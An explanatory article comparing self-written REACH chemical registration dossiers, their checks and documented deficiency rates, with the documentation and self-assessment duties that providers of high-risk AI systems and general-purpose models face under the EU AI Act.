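# Incomplete REACH registration dossiers as a warning about AI documentation written by providers

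## What must chemical companies and AI providers document, and who checks it?

REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) is the European Union's general law on chemicals. A company that wants to make or import one tonne or more of a substance a year must first write a registration dossier, a file on the substance's hazards, uses and exposure, and submit it to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). The company that files, called the registrant, is responsible for what the dossier contains, because Article 1 of REACH, *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), requires manufacturers, importers and industrial users to ensure themselves that their substances do not harm people or the environment.

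The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives AI companies a similar duty. The provider of an AI system must write its technical documentation. A provider is the body that develops the system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. In many cases the provider also decides whether the system meets the law's requirements.

Chemical companies write their own safety files, and the authorities never examine most of them closely. Companies have filed these dossiers since 2008, and when ECHA and German authorities reviewed them, they found many deficient. There is no such record yet for high-risk AI systems, because the rules do not apply before December 2027. How far the chemical record can serve as evidence about AI documentation depends a good deal on the details of the two procedures, which are easiest to follow with a single product in each.

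### A solvent at 1,200 tonnes a year

Suppose a company in Ghent wants to make 1,200 tonnes a year of a new industrial solvent. Under Article 5 of REACH, headed "No data, no market", the company may not make or sell the solvent in the EU without registering it.

The amount of data the dossier needs depends on tonnage. Four annexes list the standard information required from 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year. The lists are cumulative, so all four apply to the solvent. Each property the dossier must cover is called an endpoint. The lowest list includes skin sensitisation, mutations in bacteria, toxicity to water fleas and breakdown in the environment. From 10 tonnes, the company needs a 28-day toxicity study in animals. It must also write a chemical safety report, which sets out how people and the environment come into contact with the solvent and how users can control the risk. From 100 tonnes,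 it needs a 90-day study and a study of harm to unborn young. From 1,000 tonnes, it needs a study of harm to unborn young in another species and a long study of fertility and the offspring's development.

If the company lacks data from an animal study listed in the two upper annexes, it puts a testing proposal in the dossier before running the study, and ECHA must examine every proposal. If the test involves vertebrates, ECHA publishes the proposal and gives outsiders 45 days to send in existing data that might make the test unnecessary. For a new substance, ECHA has 180 days from the registration to draft a decision, and the company may already be selling the solvent during that time.

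The company can also omit a standard test if it can justify doing so, which REACH calls an adaptation. One kind is read-across, where the company argues that its solvent behaves like a chemically similar substance and uses that substance's test results instead. Another is waiving, where the company argues that a test is technically impossible or unnecessary, for example because nobody comes into contact with the solvent. Adaptations save animals and money, and the legislators meant companies to use them. But they also replace some of the test results in the dossier with arguments, which take longer to check.

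Suppose a Polish firm imports the same solvent. The two companies have to file jointly. One of them, the lead registrant, submits the hazard data for both, while each describes its own version of the substance. ECHA tells registrants in *Information on manual verification at completeness check* (2024) not to copy the lead registrant's analytical or compositional data. The importer may opt out of parts of the shared data if it explains why, for instance because the cost would be disproportionate or because it disagrees about which study to use.

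#### The completeness check

When the dossier arrives, ECHA has three weeks to do a completeness check, confirming that the required parts are present and that the company has paid the fee. If something is missing, ECHA sets a deadline, and if the company misses it, ECHA rejects the registration and keeps the fee. Otherwise, ECHA gives the solvent a registration number. The second paragraph of reachonline.eu's *Article 20* excludes "an assessment of the quality or the adequacy" of the data or justifications from this check.

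That limit has stayed in place, but ECHA has changed how it looks for missing parts. At first it relied on software. It then revised the automatic rules and added a manual step, which began in June 2016. In its slides presenting the revision, ECHA stressed that the legal requirements would not change. Teknoscienze's *Enhanced completeness check delivers its first results* reports that ECHA staff manually verified 1,653 dossiers in the first period after the manual step began, a third of those submitted, and asked for better information in 329 of them. Justifications for waiving were a problem in 136 dossiers and the identity of the substance in 180. Registrants fixed 95% of the dossiers at the second attempt.

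ECHA's 2024 document lists six areas for manual verification:

- substance identity
- waiving justifications
- proposals for tests on vertebrates
- the chemical safety report
- reasons for opting out of the joint submission
- the special requirements for nanoforms (versions of a substance made of extremely small particles)

Under the instructions on waiving tests, staff come fairly close to judging a dossier's content. A registrant who claims that a test is technically impossible must name the method attempted and the property of the substance that prevented the test, and staff count a justification as complete only if it falls within the grounds that REACH allows. Since June 2023, after ECHA's Board of Appeal ruled on the point, they have also refused one once-common ground, the outcome of the company's own chemical safety assessment, for certain endpoints on long-term aquatic toxicity and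 degradation. Mondaq's *ECHA announces changes to completeness checks* (2023) reports that in May 2023 ECHA began checking dossiers against amended information requirements, including updates of old registrations that had passed before.

The exclusion in Article 20 still has a practical effect. Suppose the Ghent company replaces its 90-day study with read-across from another solvent. The company enters its argument as a study record, and read-across records are not on the list of six areas, so nobody at ECHA checks at this stage whether the two solvents act alike in the body.

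#### The compliance check and after

ECHA may run a compliance check on any registration, but the check may come years later or never. ECHA can check whether the data meet the requirements in the annexes, whether the adaptations follow the rules for adaptations, whether the safety report is sound, and whether the proposed protective measures are adequate. ECHA's *What is Compliance Check?* distinguishes an overall check, which covers everything in the dossier that matters for safe use, from a targeted one, which may be just a computer screening of the whole database for one or two endpoints. A targeted check that finds major failings can become an overall one.

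The European Union originally required ECHA to check at least 5% of the dossiers it received in each tonnage band, giving priority to certain groups, such as dossiers whose registrants had opted out of shared data. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2020/507* (2020) raised the minimum to 20%. A dossier counts towards the quota once ECHA has sent the registrant a draft or final decision, or has closed the check without one. In a statement reposted by the news service Chemycal, ECHA said it had checked more than 2,700 dossiers in ten years of evaluation. The checks had covered 25% of high-volume substances.

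If ECHA selects the solvent and finds the read-across unconvincing, it has 12 months from the start of the check to prepare a draft decision ordering the missing study. The company has 30 days to comment, and member states then have another 30 days to propose amendments. If no member state proposes any, ECHA adopts the decision. Otherwise, ECHA may modify the draft and must refer it to a committee of member states, which has 60 days to agree unanimously. If the committee doesn't agree, the Commission takes over. The company can appeal. It can also stop making the solvent when it receives the draft, and then its registration lapses and ECHA can't ask for anything more under this procedure.

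A final decision sets a deadline for the registrant to supply the data. ECHA then checks in a follow-up evaluation whether the registrant has done so. This process can take years. In General Court case T-192/22, reproduced on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu, ECHA issued its first compliance decision in December 2017. In June 2020, it concluded that the dossier still fell short and told the company that it had informed the Italian authorities.

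ECHA cannot take a substance off the market on the basis of a compliance check. Enforcement falls to the member states, which set their own penalties. Chemycal's *Revocation of the REACH Registration Decisions* summarises a paper in which ECHA said that, under the present text, it cannot revoke the registration of a company that ignores a final evaluation decision, such as a demand for a toxicity study. ECHA can, however, reject a registration as incomplete if a fee is unpaid. In September 2021 it rejected one that had passed its completeness check in 2014, and barred the company from using the registration number, because the company had not paid a top-up fee. The company appealed.

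The Commission had planned to change this by revising REACH. The revision would have introduced a procedure for revoking registration numbers when companies persistently failed to comply with evaluation decisions, according to H2Compliance's *EU REACH Revision*. The Commission has shelved the plan for now. Commissioner Jessika Roswall told members of the European Parliament on 27 April 2026 that the Commission would not issue the proposal, according to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). The Commission could still make technical amendments to the annexes, as Lorusso (2026) points out in *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?*, but it is not clear which ones it will pursue.

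### A recruitment tool under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 13 June 2024 sets its strictest requirements, short of a ban, for high-risk AI systems. A system can become high-risk in two ways. Its use may appear in Annex III, which lists sensitive areas such as hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and border control. Or the system may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs outside assessment under other EU law, such as a medical device or a lift.

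The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026 and published in the Official Journal on 24 July, amends the 2024 AI Act. It mainly delays the high-risk rules, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the operative articles. Under these, a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

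A hypothetical firm of 60 people in Lyon releases a recruitment tool in 2028. The tool reads job applications and ranks the candidates, a use listed in Annex III.

#### The file and the self-assessment

Before the sale the firm must draw up technical documentation under Article 11, and it must keep it up to date afterwards. Annex IV lists the minimum content. For this tool the file would describe:

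- the intended purpose, the design of the system and the computing resources behind it
- where the training data came from, and how the firm selected, labelled and cleaned them
- the tests, with dated and signed reports, and the tool's accuracy, including for the particular groups of people on whom employers will use it
- the known risks, the measures against them and the arrangements for human oversight
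- the technical standards the firm applied, and its plan for monitoring the tool once it is on sale

A small or medium-sized enterprise may supply the information required by Annex IV in a simplified manner, on a form that the Commission must create. The 2026 regulation gives the same option to small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise but have fewer than 750 staff. Annex IV still applies to them.

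The provider must then complete a conformity assessment, the procedure that establishes before sale whether the system meets the legal requirements. For recruitment and most other uses listed in Annex III, Article 43 prescribes internal control, in which no outside assessor takes part. Under Annex VI, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its own technical documentation to assess whether the tool meets the requirements, and verifies that the way it designed the tool and plans to monitor it matches that documentation.

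The Lyon firm then signs an EU declaration of conformity, a statement that the tool complies, and affixes the CE marking, the sign that a product meets EU rules. It registers itself and the tool in an EU database that is mostly public. The entry describes the tool's purpose, the data it uses and its basic logic, and includes the instructions for use and a copy of the declaration. The database does not include the technical documentation, which the firm keeps for ten years and gives to authorities on request.

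#### When an outsider must look

Notified bodies, which are independent organisations designated to carry out conformity assessments, are mainly involved in assessing biometric systems and regulated products. Providers of systems for remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation or emotion recognition must use a notified body unless they have fully applied harmonised standards (technical standards that the EU has recognised for the purpose) or the Commission's common specifications, in which case they can choose internal control instead.

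For a product such as a medical device, the assessment required by the product's own law also covers the AI requirements. According to the recitals of the 2026 regulation, putting a high-risk AI system into a product does not automatically mean that a notified body must assess the product. If the product's law lets a manufacturer assess its own product on the basis of harmonised standards, the manufacturer can still do so, provided that it also applies standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

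#### Systems that providers exempt themselves

A provider whose system falls under Annex III may still conclude that it is not high-risk. Article 6(3) allows this if the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for a human assessment. Systems that profile people never qualify, so the Lyon firm could not use the exemption for a tool that ranks candidates by their likely performance. The firm could probably use it for a program that only puts CVs into a uniform layout.

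The provider alone judges whether its system is not high-risk. Article 6(4) requires it to document its assessment before sale and give the documentation to national authorities on request. The provider must also register such systems in the EU database. The Commission proposed abolishing this duty in November 2025, but the final text keeps it and shortens the entry by deleting points 7 and 9 from the relevant section of Annex VIII. In the 2024 version, point 7 was a short summary of the grounds on which the provider considered the system not high-risk, and point 9 was a list of the member states where it was available. The provider must still state which of the conditions in Article 6(3) it relies on, so the public can see that it has exempted a system and under which condition, but can no longer see its reasoning.

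#### After the sale

Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products already on the market, can demand a system's technical documentation, its training and test data and, under stricter conditions, its source code. They can order a provider to correct, withdraw or recall a system. They can also re-examine a system that its provider has declared not high-risk. The Act sets no annual quota of files for them to check.

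The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises some systems instead. If the Lyon firm had built its tool on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office would supervise the firm under the 2026 regulation, and the French authority would not. The office can inspect premises, copy records, order access to a system and appoint outside experts. It can also fine a provider and add penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day the provider fails to comply. If such a system needs third-party assessment before sale, the AI Office is responsible for the assessment and the Commission entrusts the work to notified bodies.

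### General-purpose models

The firm would more likely build on somebody else's model. Providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and are built into other companies' products, have had separate documentation duties under Article 53 since August 2025.

The model's provider must write a file on the model and keep it up to date. Under Annex XI of the EU AI Act, the file must include the model's architecture and number of parameters, the training process, the data, the computing power and the energy consumption. For the most capable models, which the Act treats as carrying systemic risk, the file must also describe the evaluations and any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Providers of free and open-source models need not write the file unless their model is in that group.

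The provider provides the file to the AI Office on request, gives separate information to companies that build on the model, and publishes a summary of its training content. A model needs neither a conformity assessment before release nor a CE marking. The AI Office can evaluate a model itself, for instance when the documents it has obtained are insufficient, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

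The two invented products would go through the following procedures.

| | REACH: the solvent | AI Act: the recruitment tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Who writes the file** | The registrants, who share most of the hazard data | The provider |
| **Who receives it** | ECHA, before sale | Nobody automatically; authorities can demand it from the provider |
| **Check before sale** | ECHA checks that the required parts are present, but not whether the science is adequate | The provider checks its own system and documentation |
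| **Open to the public** | Much of the dossier, including results and summaries of studies unless ECHA accepts a claim of confidentiality; full study reports are not | The database entry, with the instructions for use and the declaration of conformity; the technical documentation is not |

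## How many REACH dossiers were found deficient?

ECHA reported that 69% of the dossiers it had checked by the end of 2013 fell short of REACH's requirements. Two German authorities, the Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) and the Environment Agency (UBA), put the share at 58% in 2015, and in 2018 BfR put it at 32% for the same dossiers. The three percentages are compatible because the authorities chose their dossiers in different ways and did not all count the same thing.

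### ECHA's own checks

The first big registration deadline was 1 December 2010. By the end of 2013, ECHA had concluded compliance checks on 1,130 (5.7%) of the dossiers above 100 tonnes that companies had submitted for that deadline. According to ECHA's announcement, *Target met for 5% compliance checks of the 2010 registration dossiers*, 69% of the checked dossiers did not comply.

ECHA looked for weak dossiers by screening its database electronically for likely problems, and about 70% of its checks were targeted rather than overall. Staff picked some dossiers for overall checks at random and others because they raised concerns, according to ECHA's *Evaluation under REACH Progress Report 2013* (2014). The rate for the random dossiers alone would be a much better guide to registrations in general, but the 69% covers all the groups together.

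ECHA's executive director, Geert Dancet, said in the announcement that the high proportion was no surprise, given how the agency had chosen the dossiers. ECHA also found failings in 61% of the 928 checks it concluded during 2013, but *REACH Evaluation Report 2013* (2014) says that the selection makes this share unreliable as an indicator. Tony Musu of the European Trade Union Confederation nevertheless treated the 61% as a sign of the quality of industry's data, in an abstract printed in BfR's *Mind the Gap* (2015). ECHA's caution seems right, because the failure rate will rise if the agency gets better at spotting weak dossiers, even if nothing in the database has changed.

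In 2018 ECHA asked for more information in 211 of 286 evaluations (74%), and in 2020 it issued 240 draft decisions from 271 checks (89%). The higher share in 2020 does not show that dossiers got worse. Both figures also come from an early stage of the procedure, since a company that receives a draft decision can still avoid a final one by supplying the data.

Dividing a year's final decisions by its checks gives an even worse estimate of the failure rate. For 2024, JD Supra's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers* gives 313 checks and 208 decisions, a ratio of 66%. For 2025, ECHA's figures were 214 checks and 208 decisions, or 97%. Because the procedure is slow, a decision sent in 2025 may well come from a check begun in 2024. One overall check can also lead to more than one decision, because ECHA examines the identity of the substance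 before the hazard data.

### The German screening of 1,814 dossiers

UBA commissioned BfR to examine the whole highest tonnage band, which covers substances registered at 1,000 tonnes a year or more. *REACH Compliance* (Springer, Herrmann and colleagues, 2015) began with all 1,932 dossiers in this band from lead registrants and companies that had registered on their own for "phase-in" substances (broadly, those already on the market before REACH). The team set aside 118, nearly all because the data were in a shared file for a group of substances, and screened the other 1,814. The result therefore avoids ECHA's selection problem and has almost no sampling error.

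The team looked at eight endpoints:

- genetic toxicity
- toxicity after repeated doses
- developmental and reproductive toxicity
- biotic degradation (breakdown by living organisms)
- abiotic degradation (breakdown by chemical processes such as reaction with water)
- build-up in living things (bioaccumulation)
- toxicity to aquatic life
- exposure of the environment

The assessors followed a decision tree for each endpoint. For example, the Ghent company needs a 90-day study for its solvent. If the dossier contained one, done on the solvent itself and under an accepted test guideline, the endpoint was "compliant". If the company had used read-across instead, the assessors marked the endpoint "complex", meaning undecided, because they had no time to judge the argument. If the company had filed only the 28-day study and given no reason for leaving out the longer one, the endpoint was "non-compliant".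 One non-compliant endpoint made the whole dossier non-compliant.

On this test, 1,043 dossiers (58%) failed. Another 770 (42%) had no failed endpoints but at least one that was undecided, and one dossier passed on all eight. Half of the failing dossiers failed on only one endpoint, and a third failed on two. UBA's *Chemicals Regulation REACH*, the press release on the study, states that 27% of all dossiers failed on two or more. It also mentions seven requirements, while the full study has eight.

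Counting endpoint entries instead of dossiers gives a different result. Each dossier had eight entries, making 14,512 in all. Only 13% of these were non-compliant, while 23% were compliant, 62% were undecided, and the rest were proposals for new tests. The non-compliant share ranged from 3% for bioaccumulation to 28% for genetic toxicity. About three quarters of the bioaccumulation entries were undecided, however, so the 3% does not show that the data were good.

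### How 12.5% of entries becomes 58% of dossiers

The detailed table in the study by Springer and colleagues contains 1,814 failed entries, which is 12.5% of all entries and an average of exactly one per dossier. If each of the eight endpoints failed 12.5% of the time, independently of the others, about 66% of dossiers (1 − 0.875⁸) would have at least one failure. About 39% (8 × 0.125 × 0.875⁷) would have exactly one, and about 26% would have two or more.

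The actual shares were 58% and 27%. So a modest error rate per endpoint is enough to make most dossiers fail, even if most companies are not careless throughout. The failures clustered slightly, falling on 1,043 dossiers (1.74 each on average), whereas independent failures would have fallen on about 1,190 (1.52 each).

The assumption of equal rates is false, but using the actual rates barely changes the result (67% and 26%). The number of endpoints matters more. With seven endpoints at 12%, the same calculation gives 59% and 20%, which makes the observed 27% look like strong clustering. But those inputs imply only 0.84 failures per dossier, and the actual average was one. The calculation also counts every undecided entry as not having failed, which surely understates the failures in some dossiers.

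The share of failing dossiers also depends on which endpoints the assessors count. It was 40% for the three human health endpoints, 35% for the five environmental ones, and 58% for all eight. The team accepted that failing a dossier for a single endpoint might seem severe, but defended the rule because these substances are sold in large volumes and the endpoints matter for health and the environment.

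### Why the German figure dropped to 32%

Oertel, Maul and colleagues (2017), in *REACH Compliance*, then put 6,923 of the undecided entries through a "formal check", which tested the companies' justifications against the criteria in REACH's annexes. For read-across, the assessors checked whether the dossier included a suitable study on the other substance and explained how the two were similar, but not whether the explanation was true. Even so, only 24% of the entries passed, while 33% failed and 43% stayed undecided. A further "refined check" settled some of the remaining cases.

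In September 2018 BfR (2018) published interim averages for the dossiers at 1,000 tonnes or more: 31% compliant, 32% non-compliant and about 37% undecided. These are averages over endpoints, so the figure to compare with the 32% is the 13% from 2015, not the 58%. On that basis the failure rate more than doubled. (The comparison is rough, because the later work counted developmental and reproductive toxicity separately.)

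After all the checks, 61% of the 1,814 dossiers failed on aquatic toxicity, so the share with at least one failure cannot have dropped to a third. No more than 19% of the dossiers can have passed on every endpoint, because only 19% passed on the endpoint with the lowest pass rate.

Many readers missed the change of unit. Food Packaging Forum's *Many REACH registrations non-compliant* reported that 32% of high-volume chemicals were non-compliant and 31% compliant. The European Environmental Bureau (EEB) titled its press release "A third of chemicals break EU safety laws". BfR's own wording made the mistake easy to make, because it described the figure as 32% "of the dossiers" before adding that this was an average over the endpoints.

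### Dossiers between 100 and 1,000 tonnes

For the next tonnage band, Oertel, Menz and colleagues (2020), in *REACH Compliance*, screened 2,053 dossiers that companies had submitted by March 2017, then drew 500 at random for the formal and refined checks. On average, 45% of endpoint entries were compliant, 24% were non-compliant and 31% were undecided. Failure rates ranged from 9% for reproductive toxicity to 46% for aquatic toxicity, so at least 46% of the dossiers failed on one or more endpoints. The sampling error on that 46% is about four percentage points either way, which is small compared with the uncertainty from the undecided entries.

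Reproductive toxicity had the fewest failures, but also the fewest passes (14%), because 76% of its entries were undecided. In September 2018, BfR's interim figures for this band were 44% compliant and 19% non-compliant. As the undecided share then fell from about 37% to 31%, the non-compliant share rose by nearly as much. It would be rash to assume that the remaining entries would divide the same way, or to count them as compliant.

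| German results | Dossiers failing at least one endpoint | Average per endpoint: compliant / non-compliant / undecided |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tonnes or more, first screening | 58% | 23% / 13% / 62% |
| 1,000 tonnes or more, after further checks | At least 61% | 31% / 32% / about 37% |
| 100 to 1,000 tonnes, first screening | At least 25% | 24% / 8% / 67% |
| 100 to 1,000 tonnes, random 500 after further checks | At least 46% | 45% / 24% / 31% |

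The smaller-volume dossiers may be better, but their results could also reflect other differences. REACH requires fewer studies at that level, the assessors had revised their method, and the dossiers were three years more recent. BfR stresses that its checks are not equivalent to ECHA's, which examine the science, so none of these rates can be averaged with ECHA's 69%.

The sources also disagree about which dossiers the German project covered. The 2019 action plan of the Commission and ECHA puts all of the roughly 3,800 dossiers above 1,000 tonnes. BfR gives the threshold as 100 tonnes, which is correct, because the total of 3,867 consists of 1,814 dossiers above 1,000 tonnes and 2,053 between 100 and 1,000 tonnes.

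### The industry's objections

The German chemical industry association, VCI (2015), called the criticism of its members largely unjustified, arguing in part that the assessors had judged dossiers from 2010 by guidance from 2014. ECHA had tightened its guidance over those years, and the software for writing dossiers had gained new fields. VCI said these fields stayed empty in older dossiers and so counted as defects.

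The dates are correct, but a registrant has to keep its dossier up to date, and VCI acknowledged that companies tend to postpone purely formal updates until they have new findings to add. The point about empty fields is weaker than it sounds. A common reason for failure was that a company had tested a different substance from the one it registered. On the health endpoints, a blank field led to that verdict only if the name or number given for the test material was also wrong.

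VCI had a stronger objection that the screening did not separate formal errors from missing science, which Springer and colleagues acknowledged. They rejected studies for which the company had not cited an accepted guideline, which accounted for 19 to 27% of failures on the health endpoints. A closer reading might have cleared some of these older studies. Wrong or inconsistent test material accounted for another 26 to 33%, and the team suspected that many of these companies had meant to use read-across but had not declared it. If every case in both groups were only a formal error, roughly half of the health failures would remain, which is a much smaller problem than the headline suggested but not a negligible one.

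VCI also complained that a dossier using alternatives to animal tests could never score "compliant". This was true of read-across, and it is the main reason the figure of one fully compliant dossier is so uninformative. It was not true of all alternatives, since the assessors accepted many waivers that met a clear rule in the annexes. For example, inorganic substances need no biodegradation test. When BfR did examine the alternatives, more of them failed than passed.

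VCI's last technical objection was that an automatic screening of selected sections had ignored information elsewhere, such as in the chemical safety report. For environmental exposure, however, the team did consult that report. The team also compared its health results with ECHA's official decisions on 31 dossiers and found that they largely agreed, after allowing for updates and for the adaptations it had not judged. Thirty-one dossiers are too few to validate the percentages, but the agreement is evidence against VCI's claim that the method was simply wrong.

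### Missing information and unsafe substances

A failed endpoint means that the dossier lacks a required piece of information or does not properly justify its absence, so the authorities can't tell from the file whether the substance is harmful. The EEB accused companies of marketing "hundreds of potentially dangerous chemicals", but the German figures don't show how many of the substances are dangerous.

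Oertel and colleagues estimated in 2017 that 900 of the 1,814 dossiers had potential gaps on developmental toxicity and 670 on reproductive toxicity. They noted that some companies could close these gaps without a new test, by using data they already had or making a better argument.

A compliant entry does not prove that a substance is safe. In the 2015 screening, only 95 dossiers were compliant on developmental and reproductive toxicity. More than 80% of them passed because the EU had already classified the substance as toxic to reproduction, so the company did not have to test for it again.

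## Why were the dossiers deficient, and how far were they corrected?

When the EU drafted REACH, it expected a company that lacked a required animal study to propose running one. Companies proposed studies much less often than expected and used adaptations much more often. ECHA and the Commission acknowledged this in June 2019 in the *REACH Evaluation Joint Action Plan*, their response to the poor state of the dossiers. They wrote that the adaptations very often lacked solid scientific justification and had made the dossiers slower and harder to assess.

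From 2008 to 2017, ECHA's checks mostly found gaps in data on harm to unborn young, genetic toxicity, reproductive toxicity and long-term toxicity to aquatic life, according to CHEManager's *ECHA Publishes Progress Report 2017*. Three of these usually require long animal studies, so cost is probably part of the explanation. Cost explains the gaps in genetic toxicity data less well. This endpoint had the highest failure rate in the first German screening, even though the basic test uses bacteria and is comparatively cheap.

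### Wrong test material and a rejected waiver

A dossier could also fail the assessment even if the company had run a proper test. The German assessors rejected many studies because the company had cited no accepted guideline or the test material did not match the registered substance. Suppose the Ghent company files a 90-day study of a closely related solvent as a test of its own. Even if the study is excellent, a small chemical difference can change how the body breaks down a substance, and so how toxic it is. The company has to declare the read-across and explain why the difference doesn't matter.

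A company could submit a deficient dossier without hiding anything. ECHA's staff no longer accept a company's own safety assessment as grounds for waiving certain long-term aquatic and degradation tests. The argument was partly circular because the assessment relies on the dossier's hazard data, which would have included the missing test results. But dossiers using this argument had passed the completeness check for years before the Board of Appeal ruled on it, so a company could reasonably have thought it was acceptable.

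### Explanations in the companies' favour

REACH allows tests on vertebrates only as a last resort, so a company that ordered every study in the annexes could also have broken the rules. ECHA and the Commission attributed the large number of adaptations at least partly to the legislators, who had strengthened the provisions against animal testing while adopting the law.

The requirements were also unclear in places. In the 2019 plan, the Commission committed to considering clearer wording for the annexes that list the required data and the annex on adaptations. ECHA was to hold workshops with member states to resolve "underlying differences of view", because member states' amendments to its draft decisions were slowing the procedure. If the authorities disagreed about what a dossier needed, some companies will have misjudged the requirements in good faith.

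The European Chemical Industry Council (Cefic) complains in *A 10-Point Action Plan to Simplify REACH* that authorities apply the data requirements as a tick-box exercise and that waiving a test under the general rules for adaptations is "almost impossible". It wants companies to be able to agree with ECHA in advance on what a dossier needs, since some studies take three to four years.

However, scientific disagreement can't explain most of the failures that the German authorities found. A company that disagrees with ECHA about toxicology can still write down its reasons, yet a third of the undecided entries failed even the formal check, which did not judge whether a read-across argument was correct.

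### Why companies left old dossiers alone

A study commissioned by ECHA found that some companies did not know they had to update their dossiers, some were unsure who was responsible, and many lacked the resources (Hammon, *Ongoing Dossier Updates Seen As Big REACH For Industry*). Companies can easily lose track of who is responsible in a joint registration.

Updating a dossier can also create work that a company would avoid by leaving it alone. Cefic points out that a company adding new data must revise the entire dossier to suit the latest version of ECHA's software, or the dossier will fail the completeness check. A company with one new study may therefore have to repair several old sections before it can submit it. If the company does nothing, it keeps its registration number and waits to see whether ECHA selects the dossier.

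### An illustration of the incentive to skip a test

A simple model shows how strong this incentive could be. It is only an illustration, and the sums of money in it are invented. Suppose that a test costs C, that ECHA checks a dossier with probability q, and that a company caught without the test must pay for it and also pay a penalty F. Running the test costs C. Skipping it costs q(C + F) on average. Skipping is therefore cheaper unless

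F ≥ C(1 − q)/q

If ECHA checks 5% of dossiers, the penalty must be at least 19 times the cost of the test. If it checks 20%, the penalty must be at least 4 times the cost. For a €500,000 study, the minimum penalties are €9.5 million and €2 million.

A company that supplies the missing data once ECHA orders it to may well face almost no penalty in practice. With no penalty, skipping the €500,000 study costs €25,000 on average when q is 5%, and €100,000 when q is 20%.

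Delay makes skipping the test even more attractive. If the order arrives seven years after registration and the company can earn 5% a year on its money in the meantime, paying for the test later is about 29% cheaper in today's terms, assuming its price stays the same. Even a company certain of being caught would therefore save money by waiting. At q = 20%, the penalty needed to remove the advantage rises from 4 to about 6 times the cost of the test.

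The model leaves out several things that make skipping a test less attractive. Customers may avoid a supplier with a bad record, and injured workers may sue it. The model also treats every dossier as equally likely to be checked, although ECHA looks for likely gaps. If a dossier with an obvious gap has a 60% chance of a check, a penalty of two thirds of the test's cost is enough to deter skipping. But targeting obvious gaps gives companies a reason to replace a missing test with a plausible argument, which is harder for software to detect than an empty field.

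Honest error is the biggest omission. A company that believes its read-across is sound isn't weighing the cost of a test against the risk of a penalty, and a higher fine won't improve its science. It needs clearer rules or an assessor who reads the argument.

### The 2019 action plan

The best known of the plan's 15 actions was to raise the minimum share of dossiers checked to 20%, a change the Commission adopted in 2020. ECHA was to finish with substances above 100 tonnes a year by 2023 and with the rest by 2027. Because nobody expected extra resources, it was to move staff from other work.

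European Commission's *Chemicals* (2019), the news release on the plan, promised in its headline to "scrutinise all REACH registrations by 2027". For most dossiers this meant screening, which is much less than a compliance check. Software groups substances with similar structures, and staff then sort each group into three pools:

- substances with a known concern, for which the authorities can start preparing restrictions or other measures
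- substances of low priority, because existing rules suffice or the data show little concern
- substances for which the authorities need more data before they can decide

ECHA planned compliance checks mainly for the last pool, which it expected to hold 35–40% of the substances above 100 tonnes and 20% of those below. A dossier with a legal gap could therefore remain uncorrected if ECHA already knew enough to put the substance in another pool. This is a sensible use of limited staff, but it means that ECHA could complete the plan and still leave many dossiers deficient.

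The plan also covered enforcement. ECHA was to compile the measures each member state used against companies that ignored its decisions, and to find out how far national authorities banned such companies from selling the substance. National inspectors were to try out annual reporting on their enforcement. ECHA and the Commission wrote that clear national penalties, or bans on marketing, would significantly strengthen the effect.

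Some of this work is complete. ECHA's *Annual Report 2021* (2022) records that the agency had reached conclusions on all the lower-volume substances that resemble the high-volume ones it had screened. The Commission has amended the data requirements. By the end of 2025 ECHA had screened all the high-volume dossiers, according to a summary by CIRS Group, a consultancy that sells registration services.

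### How many dossiers ECHA has checked

From 2009 to 2025, ECHA checked 16,100 registrations, or 23.5% of those submitted, according to CIRS Group's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations*. Coverage is higher for substances above 100 tonnes, about a third of which were checked.

These shares make the increase in checking look larger than it was. ECHA made 214 compliance checks in 2025, about as many as the 222 registrations it checked in 2017. But the 214 checks covered nearly 1,200 registrations, because several companies usually rely on the same data and one check can cover them all. ECHA has good reason to count this way, since each of those companies has the same gap. The checks have become more thorough, however. In 2025, 190 of the 214 were comprehensive, whereas about 70% of the early ones looked at only part of the dossier.

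ECHA's progress looks weaker when measured by substances than by dossiers. In 2019 it estimated that checking 20% of the 66,000 dossiers would cover 30% of the 16,500 substances, or about 4,950. It has since checked more than 20% of the dossiers but has apparently not reached 4,950 substances. JD Supra reports ECHA's cumulative total as 3,200 substances at the end of 2024, and CIRS Group gives 2,380 a year later. A cumulative total can't fall, so the two figures must have been counted differently and can't be used to show a trend. If either covers all tonnage bands, ECHA is well short of 4,950, and its checks in 2025 covered only 196 substances.

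ECHA also narrowly missed its 2025 targets of 200 comprehensive checks and 200 follow-up evaluations of compliance decisions, completing 190 checks and 180 evaluations. ECHA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) attributes the shortfall to IT problems and changes in team capacity.

### What companies did when ECHA asked for data

According to CIRS Group, ECHA issued 1,198 compliance decisions between 2021 and 2025, requesting 6,693 pieces of information. That averages between five and six per decision, so a dossier that ECHA checks tends to have several gaps.

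In 2025 ECHA concluded follow-up evaluations for 241 substances. In about 70% of cases the companies had supplied what it asked for, and it passed the other 30% to the member states for enforcement. (JD Supra gives exactly the same figures for 2024, which may be a coincidence or a mistake in one of the releases.)

Seventy per cent is a fairly good result for the orders, and most of these data would probably not exist without them. The other 30% is more worrying, because those companies had already been told which study was missing. According to the 2019 plan, some miss the deadline, some run a test that does not meet the conditions of the decision, and some send another inadequate adaptation.

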